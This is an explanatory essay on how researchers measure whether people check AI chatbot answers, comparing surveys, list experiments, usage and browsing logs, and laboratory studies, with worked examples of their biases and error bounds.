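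The answer that makes a respondent look good depends on the behaviour and on who is asking. Research reviewed by Vraga and Tully suggests that people tend to over-report things that seem good for society, such as following the news, and under-report less respectable ones, such as playing video games. Checking AI answers seems closer to following the news. But in interviews by Li and colleagues, one student said a teacher had told the class that AI-generated work was of guaranteed quality, and another said a teacher banned AI in assignments although almost everyone used it. The first student has little reason to exaggerate his checking to that teacher, while the second has a reason to hide any use of AI.

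People who use AI can be penalised when others find out. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first had people count emojis in pictures and let some of them look up an AI system's answer. A second group of 491 people in the UK then received 40 tokens each, which they could spend to destroy the first group's bonuses. Each token spent destroyed five of the other person's 100, and the spender gained nothing.

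| What participants knew about the other person | Average share of bonus destroyed |
|---|---|
| Had no access to AI | 9.8% |
| Used AI for none of the five tasks (observed) | 9.7% |
| Said they used AI for none | 11.5% |
| Used AI for all five tasks (observed) | 35.8% |
| Said they used AI for all five | 32.3% |

Participants punished claimed non-use slightly more than observed non-use, which suggests that they did not fully believe the claims. Even so, someone who used AI for every task would have lost 32.3% of the bonus by admitting it but only 11.5% by denying it. The experiment measured how others treat AI users, so it shows a motive for hiding AI use, not that anyone hid it. It also concerned effort more than accuracy, because everyone who faced punishment had a perfect score and the AI's answers were always right.

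To look for signs that people hide their AI use, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) gave 250 online workers a survey about drones and privacy. Software on the page recorded what the workers copied and pasted. At the end, the researchers asked them whether they had used AI to fill in the survey and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. In most versions of the survey, the researchers flagged workers who had copied a passage from it and pasted in outside text, or who had pasted text at least once for every open question.

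None of the 150 people recruited through the research platform Prolific admitted using AI, but the researchers flagged four of the 50 who took the basic version and one of the 50 who took a longer one. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 19 of the 49 people who took the basic version (38.8%) admitted using AI. Counting both admissions and copy-paste traces, the researchers suspected 41 of the 49 (83.7%). Their percentages imply that 17 people left traces and admitted using AI, 22 left traces without admitting it, and two admitted it without leaving traces.

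Of the people whose copy-paste traces suggested AI use, 44% admitted it. This is the sensitivity of the admissions only if the traces are accurate, and someone could have written an answer in another program and pasted it in. Xu and Malkin had no independent way of finding out who used AI. Some people may also have answered "no" to the question about AI almost at random because they weren't paying attention. A third of the suspected AI users failed a simple reading question, compared with 9% of the others.

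### Hiding AI use and overstating checks

Hiding AI use and overstating checking can both protect a person's reputation, but they are different false statements, so these results alone don't show that people exaggerate their checking. An employee can openly say that she uses a chatbot all day and falsely add that she checks everything. Another may check every answer but hide that he uses a chatbot at all. If asked how often he checks AI answers, he may underreport his checking by saying "never", because any other answer would reveal that he uses a chatbot.

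Hiding AI use can also distort a survey, even if everyone who answers the question about checking is honest. Many surveys ask whether people use AI and put the later questions only to those who say yes. Suppose 70 of 100 users admit to using AI and check 40% of the AI answers they receive, while the other 30 hide their use and check 10%. If everyone receives the same number of answers, the survey will show a rate of 40%, but the rate for all 100 users is 31%. The survey would instead understate the rate if people who hide their use check more than those who admit it, which is possible because an obvious AI mistake could expose them.

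The evidence on hidden AI use therefore makes it plausible that people edit their answers about AI, but researchers can't use it to correct reports of checking. To do that, they would have to study how people edit those reports.

### The list experiment

A list experiment lets people report an embarrassing act without revealing that they did it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I took a train last week" and "I phoned a relative last week". The other group sees the same four plus "I used an AI answer unchecked last week". People in both groups say how many of the statements are true for them, but not which ones.

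Suppose that the average is 1.9 in the first group and 2.5 in the second (these numbers are invented). Because chance decided who saw which list, the harmless statements should contribute about 1.9 in both groups. The extra 0.6 must come from the fifth statement, so about 60% of people used an AI answer unchecked:

2.5 − 1.9 = 0.6 = 60%

If an estimated 60% of people did this but only 40% admit it when researchers ask them directly, then about 20% conceal it, which would be a third of those who did it.

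This calculation depends on two assumptions besides the random split. The first is that the fifth statement doesn't change how people count the other four. If it made them count 0.1 fewer on average, the true figure would be 70% instead of 60%. The second is that people count the fifth statement truthfully. If one in ten of those who had used an unchecked answer still left it out, the true figure would be about 67%. People have a reason to leave it out when the other four are all true, because answering "five" would reveal that they had used an unchecked answer. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

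Careless respondents can inflate the estimate from a list experiment. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements (0 to 4) and 2.5 on a list of five (0 to 5). The difference of 0.5 is the same as if half of them had done the embarrassing thing. If one respondent in six answers this way and the true rate among the rest is 5%, the list experiment will give an estimate of about 12.5%.

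The method also gives up a lot of precision, because the harmless statements add variation that has nothing to do with AI. Suppose that researchers ask 1,000 people directly and 40% say yes. The standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015

This gives a 95% margin of about 3 percentage points either way. Now suppose that they run the list experiment with another 1,000 people, 500 in each group. If the number of harmless statements people count has a variance of 1, and is unrelated to whether they used an unchecked answer, the second group's total has a variance of 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.24. The standard error of the difference is

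√(1 / 500 + 1.24 / 500) ≈ 0.067

The margin is now about 13 points, so the estimate of 60% could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 73%, and the 20 points of apparent concealment anywhere from about 7 to 33. The list experiment would need nearly 19,000 people to match the precision of the direct question. Using harmless statements that give most people similar totals would lower this number, but the direct question would still need far fewer people.

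Even a very large list experiment would deal only with the paralegal's last step. He would still have to decide what "unchecked" means and remember what he did last week. If he thinks rereading an answer counts as checking it, he will sincerely leave the fifth statement out of his total. The result also applies only to the group, so researchers can't compare any one person's answer with a log.

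## What usage logs record and what they miss

A usage log doesn't depend on what people remember or want to admit, but it contains only the actions that pass through one piece of software. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot two questions. She checks the first answer in a printed drug guide, and she opens a link under the second because the article looks interesting. The chat transcript shows no checks. Her browser history shows one opened source for two answers, which gives a checking rate of 50%. That rate is correct only by coincidence, because the source she opened belongs to the answer she didn't check.

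| Log | What can count as a check | What stays invisible | What researchers can wrongly count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat transcript | A message that questions an answer or asks for a source | Everything outside the chat, including web searches and running code | A request for sources to fill a bibliography |
| Search-engine clicks | Opening a link on the results page | Later searches, other apps, books, colleagues | A link opened for more detail |
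| Whole-browser record | Visiting another site during or after a chat | Phones, books, colleagues, programs outside the browser | A nearby search about something else |

### Chat transcripts

The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) uses transcripts to measure how skilfully people work with AI. It starts from a list of 24 behaviours that professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed with Anthropic. Researchers can observe only 11 of them in a chat. The other 13 include being honest about AI's part in a piece of work and thinking about the consequences of sharing it.

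Anthropic analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges, after screening out greetings, test messages and small talk. It used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4, to classify whether each of the 11 behaviours occurred anywhere in a conversation, with a separate classifier for each behaviour. For seven of the behaviours, Anthropic gave separate rates for conversations that included an artifact, meaning an output such as code, a document or an interactive tool.

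| Behaviour | All conversations | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterates and refines | 85.7% | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Clarifies the goal | 51.1% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Gives examples of what good looks like | 41.1% | 52.9% | 39.5% |
| Specifies format and structure | 30.0% | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Sets how Claude should interact | 30.0% | – | – |
| Says what tone and style to use | 22.7% | – | – |
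| Notices that Claude may lack context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Defines the audience | 17.6% | – | – |
| Questions reasoning that doesn't hold up | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Asks Claude about the approach before starting | 10.1% | – | – |
| Checks facts and claims that matter | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Fact-checking was the rarest of the 11 behaviors, appearing in 8.7% of conversations, or about 855. A conversation counted if the user checked at least once, however many answers Claude gave. If every conversation contained ten answers and each user who checked did so only once, users would have checked fewer than one answer in 100 overall.

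The rate also depends on which behaviours count as checking. Questioning Claude's reasoning could count, as could noticing that it lacks context. A conversation can show several behaviours, so adding their rates could count some conversations more than once. The share of conversations with at least one of the three is between 20.3%, if the two rarer behaviours occur only alongside the most common one, and 44.8%, if the three never overlap. The 28.7% from Biswas and Lin also came from transcripts, but it is a share of answers, not conversations.

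Anthropic tested whether its rates were stable. Most varied by 1 to 5 points from day to day, and by 3 points or less across six languages. But a classifier that makes the same mistakes every day will also give steady results, so stable rates may still be inaccurate. False alarms matter most for rare behaviours. If the classifier wrongly found fact-checking in 5% of the conversations without any, a sample in which nobody checked would still produce a rate of 5%. A user who pastes in a newspaper article and asks Claude to verify it could trigger a false alarm, because she is checking the article and not Claude.

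Checks that find a mistake are also more likely to appear in transcripts. Suppose a user compares 20 answers with a textbook and finds that 18 are right. She has no reason to tell the chatbot about those 18, but she may write back about the two mistakes. A researcher reading the transcript would then see only two checks and might conclude that she checks only when something looks wrong.

### Why users seem to check artifacts less

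Users checked facts in 9.2% of the 8,621 conversations without an artifact and 5.5% of the 1,209 with one, a rate about 40% lower. Chance is unlikely to explain this 3.7-point difference, which has a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.4 points either way.

The amount of back-and-forth doesn't explain it either. Across the whole sample, users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations with refinement and 3.2% of those without, partly because someone who sends more messages has more opportunities to question something. Users refined their work more often in conversations with artifacts, so those conversations should have contained more recorded checks.

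Anthropic offers three explanations. People may treat a polished output as finished. They may be making something, such as an app layout, where looks or function matter more than facts. Or they may be checking the output outside the chat, by running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague.

Checking outside the chat could erase the difference even if it were uncommon. Suppose that users made a check elsewhere in 4% of the artifact conversations that show none, and in none of the others:

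5.5% + 4% × 94.5% ≈ 9.3%

That is slightly more than the 9.2% for conversations without artifacts. The 4% figure is low for code, since over half of the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues analysed mentioned running it. People can also check factual answers outside the chat, so the comparison depends on how much more often they check artifacts that way.

Anthropic describes users who create artifacts as "less evaluative", a broader claim than its data support. The transcripts show that these users question Claude less in the chat, but not whether they check its output less overall, which Anthropic acknowledges. The sample also covers only one week and one chatbot, and Anthropic expects it to lean towards early adopters.

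### Clicks on AI search summaries

Search engines increasingly place an AI-written summary above the results, with links to its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports how 900 American adults used these summaries while an app tracked their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced a summary. People clicked a source in the summary on 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

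A page without a summary has no AI answer to check, and people click its results to find an answer in the first place. The difference between 15% and 8% therefore doesn't show a fall in checking. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI summaries substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results among 1,000 users over two weeks. People do seem to skip some visits because of the summaries, but those visits weren't checks on AI answers.

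Pew had to infer clicks from a list of the web addresses each person visited, with times. In April, it reran the searches people had made in March and saved the results, along with any AI summary and up to three of the summary's sources. If the next address a person had visited after the original search matched one of those sources, Pew counted a click on the summary.

This method can go wrong in several ways. Google may have shown a different summary in March, or none. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) explain in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that a desktop page highlighted at most three sources until the user asked for more. Someone who opened the fifth source would therefore count as leaving Google for a different site, unless that source was also among the ordinary results. Pew could also overcount clicks on the summary, because it credited the summary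 when a page appeared both there and in the ordinary results, even if the person had clicked the ordinary result.

Some real checks would be recorded under labels that don't suggest checking. A person who searched again to confirm the summary would count as "continuing to search Google". A person who left the browser for five seconds to open a saved document or message a colleague would count as ending her session. Sessions ended on 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. Many of those people had probably found what they wanted, but the browsing data can't distinguish them from anyone who left to check somewhere else.

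### Survey claims beside browsing data

In a survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), about a third of people who had recently seen AI search answers said they regularly clicked through to the sources.

| | Reuters Institute | Pew Research Center |
|---|---|---|
| People | Those who recalled seeing an AI search answer in the past week, from samples of about 2,000 in each of six countries | 900 US adults with a tracked device |
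| Period | Usual behaviour, asked about in June and July 2025 | March 2025 |
| Unit | People | Visits to results pages |
| Result | 33% always or often click through, 37% sometimes, 28% rarely or never | A click on a summary's source in 1% of visits |

Subtracting 1% from 33% would give a gap of 32 points that describes nobody, since the people, places, months and units all differ.

The Reuters Institute's results seem further from Pew's than its description, "broadly in line", suggests. If 100 people each see 20 summaries, a click rate of 1% means 20 clicks on 2,000 summaries. Even if all 20 came from the 33 people who say they click always or often, those people would have clicked on about 3% of the summaries they saw, which few people would call "often".

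Some of the 33 people may have been thinking of any link on the page. Adding the clicks on ordinary results raises Pew's rate from 1% to about 9%, or 180 clicks in the imaginary group. If these 33 people made all of them, they clicked on 27% of their pages, which makes "often" easier to believe. The two studies therefore give some reason to suspect overreporting, but they can't show how much there is.

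Survey and browsing figures can also mislead when they nearly match. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they ever read the summaries. In the browsing data, 58% of people made at least one search in March 2025 that produced one. The survey measured whether people ever read summaries, while the browsing data recorded whether a summary appeared in their results during a single month, so the similar percentages don't show that people reported their reading accurately.

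### When a click is not a check

People open links for many reasons. In the Reuters Institute survey, 46% of those who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people clicked mainly to verify, those who distrusted the answers would have more reason to click. The Reuters Institute suggests that people use the links to learn more, but adds that they may instead have come to trust the answers because the sources they opened agreed with them.

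The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports the reasons people in 27 countries and territories gave for clicking from a chatbot to a news source. Wanting more detail was the most common reason, given by 51% of those who clicked. But chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about its source. A log would record the same visit whatever the reason.

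Someone who opens a source for more detail may notice that it contradicts the answer, even though she didn't doubt the answer and so wasn't checking it. She should probably be included in a study of how many errors go unnoticed, but not in one of whether people tell the truth about their checking.

The 2026 survey also produced two very different headline figures from the same replies. According to Press Gazette, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original sources. The Reuters Institute gives 4% because it counts everyone in the survey, and only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news (42% of 9% is about 4%). The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 4% in the same sentence as the share of "active users" who trust AI news, so readers could easily mistake it for a share of users and underestimate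 how many of them report clicking through by a factor of ten.

### Whole-browser records

A record of all browsing can show what people do after a chatbot conversation, even if they don't use a link in the answer. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used records from the measurement company Comscore to study how much traffic ChatGPT sent to other websites from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. A study of whether people check ChatGPT's answers would start from the same visits.

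The researchers grouped page loads of one conversation into a session, starting a new one after a gap of more than an hour. They counted a visit to another website if the browser sent ChatGPT's address as the referrer (the page the visitor came from). Of 409,133 sessions, 5.4% included at least one such visit. In July 2025, the only month with good coverage of individual messages, a visit followed 1.3% of logged-in users' messages. There were 168,111 visits in total, or about 41 for every 100 sessions. A reader could mistake 1.3%, 5.4% or 41% for the rate at which people open ChatGPT's sources.

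Many of the answers had no sources to open. ChatGPT's search feature reached different groups of users in stages, and the monthly share of sessions with a visit rose from about 2.6% to a peak near 6.7%. The low early rate partly reflects a lack of links.

The browser records also leave out many possible checks:

- A visit without a referrer doesn't count, so neither does one that begins when someone types an address.
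- The researchers excluded search engines as destinations. If a user puts ChatGPT's claim into Google and reads a page she finds there, that page counts as a visit from Google.
- They also dropped document downloads, so a cited paper that opens as a PDF may not appear.
- The panel covers desktop computers, and a check on a phone leaves no trace.

Searches near a ChatGPT session are much more common than clicks from one. In the half hour before or after, 79% of sessions had a visit to or from Google, Bing or Yahoo. Some of those searches were surely checks on ChatGPT's answers, but any made before the chat can't have been, and those made afterwards may have been unrelated. The records contained neither ChatGPT prompts nor search terms, so Shi and colleagues couldn't match searches to prompts. Counting every nearby search as a check would give a rate of at least 79%, while counting only visits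 from ChatGPT would give 5.4%.

Even the 5.4% includes visits that had nothing to do with checking. Of the visits from ChatGPT whose landing page the researchers could classify, 24.4% went to a website's homepage, which is rarely the place to confirm a claim. Online tools such as design and productivity apps had a share of visits from ChatGPT that was 8.8 points higher than their share from Google, and people usually open these tools to use them rather than to check an answer.

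More detailed logs can remove some of this uncertainty. *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension for laboratory studies that records search terms, scrolling, tab switches and the text under the mouse pointer. It also saves AI summaries when they appear, so researchers don't have to repeat the search later, when Google may show a different summary. Unlike the extension that Yazan and colleagues used, SearchLog can help researchers tell whether someone read a page or ignored it. But a participant who reads a page to the end may be reading out of interest rather than to check the answer, and the extension doesn't record when a participant checks by asking another person.

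### Bounds for unseen checks

Researchers who can't see every check can still work out limits for the true rate. Suppose that a log shows a check for 10 of 100 answers, and that people checked up to a quarter of the other 90 somewhere else. If every logged check is real, the lowest possible rate is 10%. The highest is

10% + 25% × 90% = 32.5%

In general, if *L* is the logged rate and *u* is the largest plausible share of the remaining answers that people checked elsewhere, then

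*L* ≤ true rate ≤ *L* + *u* × (1 − *L*)

Without any limit on *u*, the true rate could be anything from 10% to 100%.

In the same calculation, some logs contribute little to the upper limit. With *u* at 25%, the upper limit is about 26% using Pew's 1% of visits, 29% using Shi and colleagues' 5.4% of sessions, and 32% using Anthropic's 8.7% of conversations. The logged rates differ almost ninefold (and use different units), but the upper limits are close together because most of each one comes from the assumption about unseen checks.

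Bounds also show when a comparison between two groups is unreliable. The checking rate would be between 5.5% and 29.1% for conversations with an artifact, and between 9.2% and 31.9% for those without. These ranges overlap so much that users could have checked artifacts more often than other answers, less often, or equally often.

If some of the logged checks aren't real, the lower limit falls too. Suppose half of the 10 logged checks were links people opened out of curiosity. Then only five answers have a real check in the log. If people checked up to a quarter of the other 95 elsewhere, the true rate is between 5% and 28.75%.

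None of this helps much if the 25% limit on unseen checks is a guess. The limit has to come from outside the log, and the obvious way to get it is by asking users.

### Asking people to label their own sessions

Programming researchers faced the same problem with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Its telemetry (the automatic record of how people use the program) showed when a suggestion appeared and whether the programmer accepted it, but not what the programmer did in between. If ten seconds passed, the programmer might have spent them reading the suggestion line by line or looking away from the screen.

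In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied what happened between logged events by asking 21 programmers to review recordings of their own Copilot sessions. The programmers labelled each interval with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code, looking up documentation, or thinking about and verifying a suggestion. The last of these took the most time, about 22% of the session. Another label was for putting off thought about a suggestion until later, so programmers might still check a suggestion after accepting it.

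These labels are still self-reports, and a programmer who watches herself stare at a suggestion may generously decide that she was verifying it. The label also combined thinking with verifying, and the 22% figure measures the share of time, not the share of suggestions. But unlike a general survey question, the method doesn't require the programmer to remember each occasion, because the recording shows it, or to sum up a month of work in a single word such as "often".

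Later studies of chatbots have used parts of this approach. Villavicencio and colleagues asked participants about each answer while they still remembered it clearly, so the study didn't need recordings.

The same idea could narrow the bounds. Suppose that researchers pick 200 answers at random from those without a logged check, ask the users what they did with each, and learn of checks on 30 of them. That is 15%, with a 95% margin of about 5 points either way. If the log shows checks for 10% of all answers, the estimate becomes

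10% + 15% × 90% = 23.5%

and the plausible range shrinks from 10–32.5% to about 19–28%, provided that people describe those 200 answers correctly.

Researchers can ask users what they did after closing a chat only if they can contact them. Anthropic worked with anonymised conversations, which protects users' privacy but rules out this kind of follow-up. The company plans to use qualitative methods to study the behaviours it can't observe.

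## How laboratory tasks change the reason to check

Laboratory tasks can record checks that usage logs miss, but their design changes how much reason people have to check.

### When a check is worth making

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot how long her passport must stay valid after her trip. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the answer is wrong. The embassy's website would reveal a mistake nine times out of ten, and being turned away at the airport would cost her £400. On average, a check saves her

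5% × 90% × £400 = £18

If looking it up takes five minutes and she values her time at £12 an hour, the check costs £1, so it is well worth it. That evening she asks the chatbot who directed a film. The two probabilities are the same, but she would value the embarrassment of a mistake at perhaps 10p. Checking would now save her less than half a penny, which is worth less than two seconds of her time.

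In general, a check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would find the mistake and lead to the right answer, *L* is the loss the error would cause, and *c* is the time and effort checking takes. Multiplying *p* by *d* gives the chance that a check prevents an error.

Few people do this calculation, and it leaves some things out, such as the risk that a misleading web page will lead someone to abandon a right answer. People also have to act on their beliefs about each term. But the rule helps show what an experiment changes, because researchers set all four terms, whether they mean to or not.

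| Term | What a researcher may do | Likely effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of a wrong answer | Make half of the answers wrong | More, if participants notice |
| *d*, chance that a check fixes it | Choose questions on which sources disagree | Less, if participants notice |
| *L*, cost of an error | Replace a real consequence with a bonus of a few pence | Less |
| *c*, cost of checking | Put a search button beside the answer | More |

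Researchers have good reasons for some of these choices. If 199 people each answer six questions, they will see only about 60 wrong answers from a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, compared with 597 from one that is wrong half the time.

When a study assigns the questions, participants have no use for the answers, so they lose little by getting them wrong. They may also know less about the topics than about what they normally ask a chatbot, which makes mistakes harder to spot from memory.

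### Six questions and a search button

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues changed all four terms. A browser extension recorded the pages that 199 people visited while answering six multiple-choice questions. The chatbot's answer to each question appeared on the page automatically, and it was right for three randomly chosen questions and wrong for the other three. A "Web Search" button next to the control for hiding the chatbot opened Google's results for the question. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot.

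One question was which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela. For each question, the researchers had picked the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's mistake, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm it. For example, a Wikipedia list ranked Venezuela ahead of Colombia.

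| What participants did | Share of participants, on any one question | Share of participants, at least once in six questions |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a page that wasn't an AI tool or summary | 54–56% | 68% |
| Opened another AI tool or an AI search summary | 18–25% | 41% |
| Sent the chatbot a message | 21–24% | 40% |
| Any of these | 69–73% | 87% |

Most people either checked every time or never did. Eighty-two people (41%) opened a non-AI page on all six questions, 63 (32%) never opened one, and 54 opened one on some questions but not others.

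These rates are much higher than the click rates in browsing data, partly because of the search button. Only 1% of the non-AI pages that people opened, or about 20 of 2,000 visits, were pages the chatbot had linked to. Counting only clicks on the chatbot's links would have shown checks on at most about 2% of the answers. Pressing the search button also counted as opening a page, so the 54–56% may include people who glanced at the results and went straight back.

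The researchers' exclusions may also have raised the checking rates. They removed 32 of the 231 participants. They excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. They also excluded people who failed attention checks, and people who gave nearly identical ratings throughout and used neither the chatbot nor any outside source. Someone who hurries through a survey accepting every answer may be a careless participant, but may also use chatbots that way at home. If none of the 32 opened a non-AI page, including them would raise the share who never did from 32% to 41%.

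### What a right answer was worth

A participant who accepted every chatbot answer would get three of the six questions right. One who checked perfectly would get all six. If participants earned £0.10 for each right answer, perfect checking would raise their expected bonus from £0.05 to £0.10 a question. The researchers also paid them £12.50 an hour, so the extra £0.05 was worth

£0.05 ÷ £12.50 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 14 seconds

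A participant who cared only about money should therefore have checked only if it took less than 14 seconds. Even this is generous. If a check led to the right answer only half the time, the gain would be worth seven seconds. And participants didn't know that half of the answers were wrong. Someone who expected one wrong answer in ten would value a perfect check at £0.01, or about three seconds. (The page wouldn't let anyone continue for the first ten seconds, so part of a quick search could have cost nothing.)

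The bonus may not have rewarded checking. Yazan and colleagues describe the £0.10 in one place as a reward for accuracy, but in another they say that participants received it "per question answered". If the second description is correct, participants earned as much for a wrong answer as for a right one, so checking could not increase their bonus.

Participants nevertheless opened a non-AI page more than half the time, so most of them can't have been checking to earn the bonus. Some probably wanted to know the answer or disliked getting things wrong, and 31 people wrote that they distrusted chatbots by default. The search button and the extension that recorded their browsing may also have led participants to think the researchers expected them to search.

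The rest of participants' pay gave them another reason to look careful. An average session lasted about 20 minutes, worth roughly £4.16 at the hourly rate, while perfect checking could add at most £0.30 to the bonus. If a participant saw a 7% chance of losing the £4.16 for careless-looking work, that risk would matter to her about as much as the whole £0.30. The hourly rate may also overstate the value of her time. If she had already set aside half an hour for the survey, she gave up very little by searching for an extra minute.

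### Are some people simply checkers?

Yazan and colleagues conclude that the decision to check depends mainly on the person, not the answer. In their model of who opened a non-AI page, differences between people accounted for roughly 90% of the variation that the measured factors didn't explain. Participants were about as likely to open a page when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. The rate of opening pages also showed no clear rise from the first question to the last, so the 50% error rate doesn't seem to have made people more suspicious.

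But the experiment could hardly have shown people adjusting their checking to the stakes or the effort involved, because every question had the same bonus, search button and format. The chance of an error did vary, but participants knew little about the topics (their average familiarity was about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7) and probably couldn't tell which answers were wrong. The traveller who checks an answer about passport rules but not one about a film's director would seem to have one fixed habit if the experiment gave her six questions about films.

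One result does fit the rule. People were more likely to open a non-AI page on questions they rated as difficult for the chatbot, which roughly means they checked more when they thought an error was more likely. But they gave this rating after each answer, so some may have rated a question as difficult because their search had already exposed a mistake.

The same problem affects the strongest predictor, trust in chatbots. People who trusted chatbots less were far more likely to open non-AI pages, and Yazan and colleagues interpret this trust as an attitude people had before the study. But the researchers measured it at the end, when anyone who had checked carefully could have found that the chatbot was wrong three times out of six. Checking may therefore have lowered people's trust, as well as low trust leading them to check.

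At the end, participants described how they had decided whether to trust the answers. Only 33 said they always checked, while 115 described checking under certain conditions and 51 didn't mention checking. But 82 people had opened a non-AI page on every question, so at least 49 of them didn't say they always checked. They either left it out, as people often do in open-ended answers, or didn't count a glance at Google's results as a check.

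### When the task decides what people can check

Researchers sometimes make checking so much harder for one group than for another that the two can no longer check in the same way. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, randomly divided 96 students at a vocational college into three groups of 32. One group could use only ChatGPT, another only the Bing search engine, and the third could use both. All three had up to 20 minutes for a problem about after-sales rules in online shopping, then ten minutes for a similar one, while the researchers recorded their eye movements and screens.

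| | ChatGPT only | Bing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average clicks on sources | 0.9 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Students who tried to cross-verify | 25.0% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Average time on the two tasks | 24.2 minutes | 29.1 minutes | 26.8 minutes |

Students in the ChatGPT-only group weren't allowed to open outside websites, so they effectively had no way to check answers independently. The first column therefore doesn't show that AI makes students careless. Ma and colleagues warn that source clicks are "affordance-dependent measures", meaning that the number of clicks depends on what each condition let students do.

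The cross-verification rates aren't quite comparable either. In the ChatGPT-only group, a student counted as trying to cross-verify if she asked ChatGPT for a second source for the same claim, which is an AI-delegated check. In the group with Bing, she had to open and compare at least two independent sources. If only independent checks count, the rate in the ChatGPT-only group is zero because those students could use only ChatGPT.

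The Bing-only group also does not show how often people check AI answers, because it had none to check. Only the group with both tools could compare an AI answer with independent sources. In that group, 78.1% of students did so at least once in about half an hour, but this figure does not measure the share of the AI's claims that they checked.

The researchers had also told every student to check relevant claims, and they caution that the results may not carry over to what students do unprompted. The 78.1% is therefore better evidence that students can check claims when asked and given the tools than that they usually check them.

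### Paying people and telling them when they are wrong

If small stakes discourage checking, raising them should make people more careful. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested something close to this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, as part of their work on "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI answer with little or no scrutiny.

In one study, participants solved short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which gave the right answer to a random selection of the problems and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

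In the third experiment, 450 people solved seven problems online, one of them without the chatbot. They were randomly assigned to two groups. The first group received $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether their answer was right. The second group received neither the bonuses nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
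|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the chatbot's answer when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Got the problem without the chatbot right | 42.4% | 64.2% |

(The first two rows cover only the problems on which people consulted the chatbot.)

People rejected wrong answers more than twice as often. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they weren't rejecting answers indiscriminately. They still accepted well over half of the wrong ones.

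The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because everyone in the first group received both. In terms of the rule, the money raised the cost of an error. The feedback could have raised people's estimate of how likely an error was, since a person who follows the chatbot and repeatedly sees "incorrect" learns not to rely on it. Most everyday users get no such feedback, so if it caused most of the difference, larger stakes alone would have less effect on them. Separating the two would take four groups: bonus only, feedback only, both and neither.

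The rejection rate is also an imperfect measure of checking. Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside help, so the experiment didn't test whether people open sources. Participants could still check the answer to a reasoning problem independently by working it out themselves, and the improvement on the problem without the chatbot suggests that people in the first group worked harder in general. But someone could reject an answer on a hunch. Someone else could work through the problem, make the same tempting mistake and agree with the chatbot, and the rejection rate wouldn't reflect that check.

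The second experiment made checking harder instead, by giving some participants only 30 seconds for each problem. People with the time limit followed 72.3% of the wrong answers, and people without it followed 74.6%, so the limit had little visible effect on rejecting an answer, which takes less time than finding a better one. When people solved problems without the chatbot, the limit lowered their accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

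People in these experiments had to open the chat themselves, and they did so on slightly more than half of the problems. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw argues that showing people an AI answer is different from letting them decide whether to consult a live assistant. Yazan and colleagues showed everyone the chatbot's answer, and about 60% of their participants never sent the chatbot a message. Some of those people might not have asked a chatbot in ordinary life. If people who avoid chatbots also trust them less and check their answers more, including those people in a study makes checking look more common than it is among actual users.

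### Why comparisons are safer than rates

A laboratory checking rate can therefore be too high or too low. Providing a search button, telling participants to check and removing those who hurried all raise it. A bonus of a few pence lowers it for anyone who would check carefully if the answer mattered to them. The sizes of these errors are unknown, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

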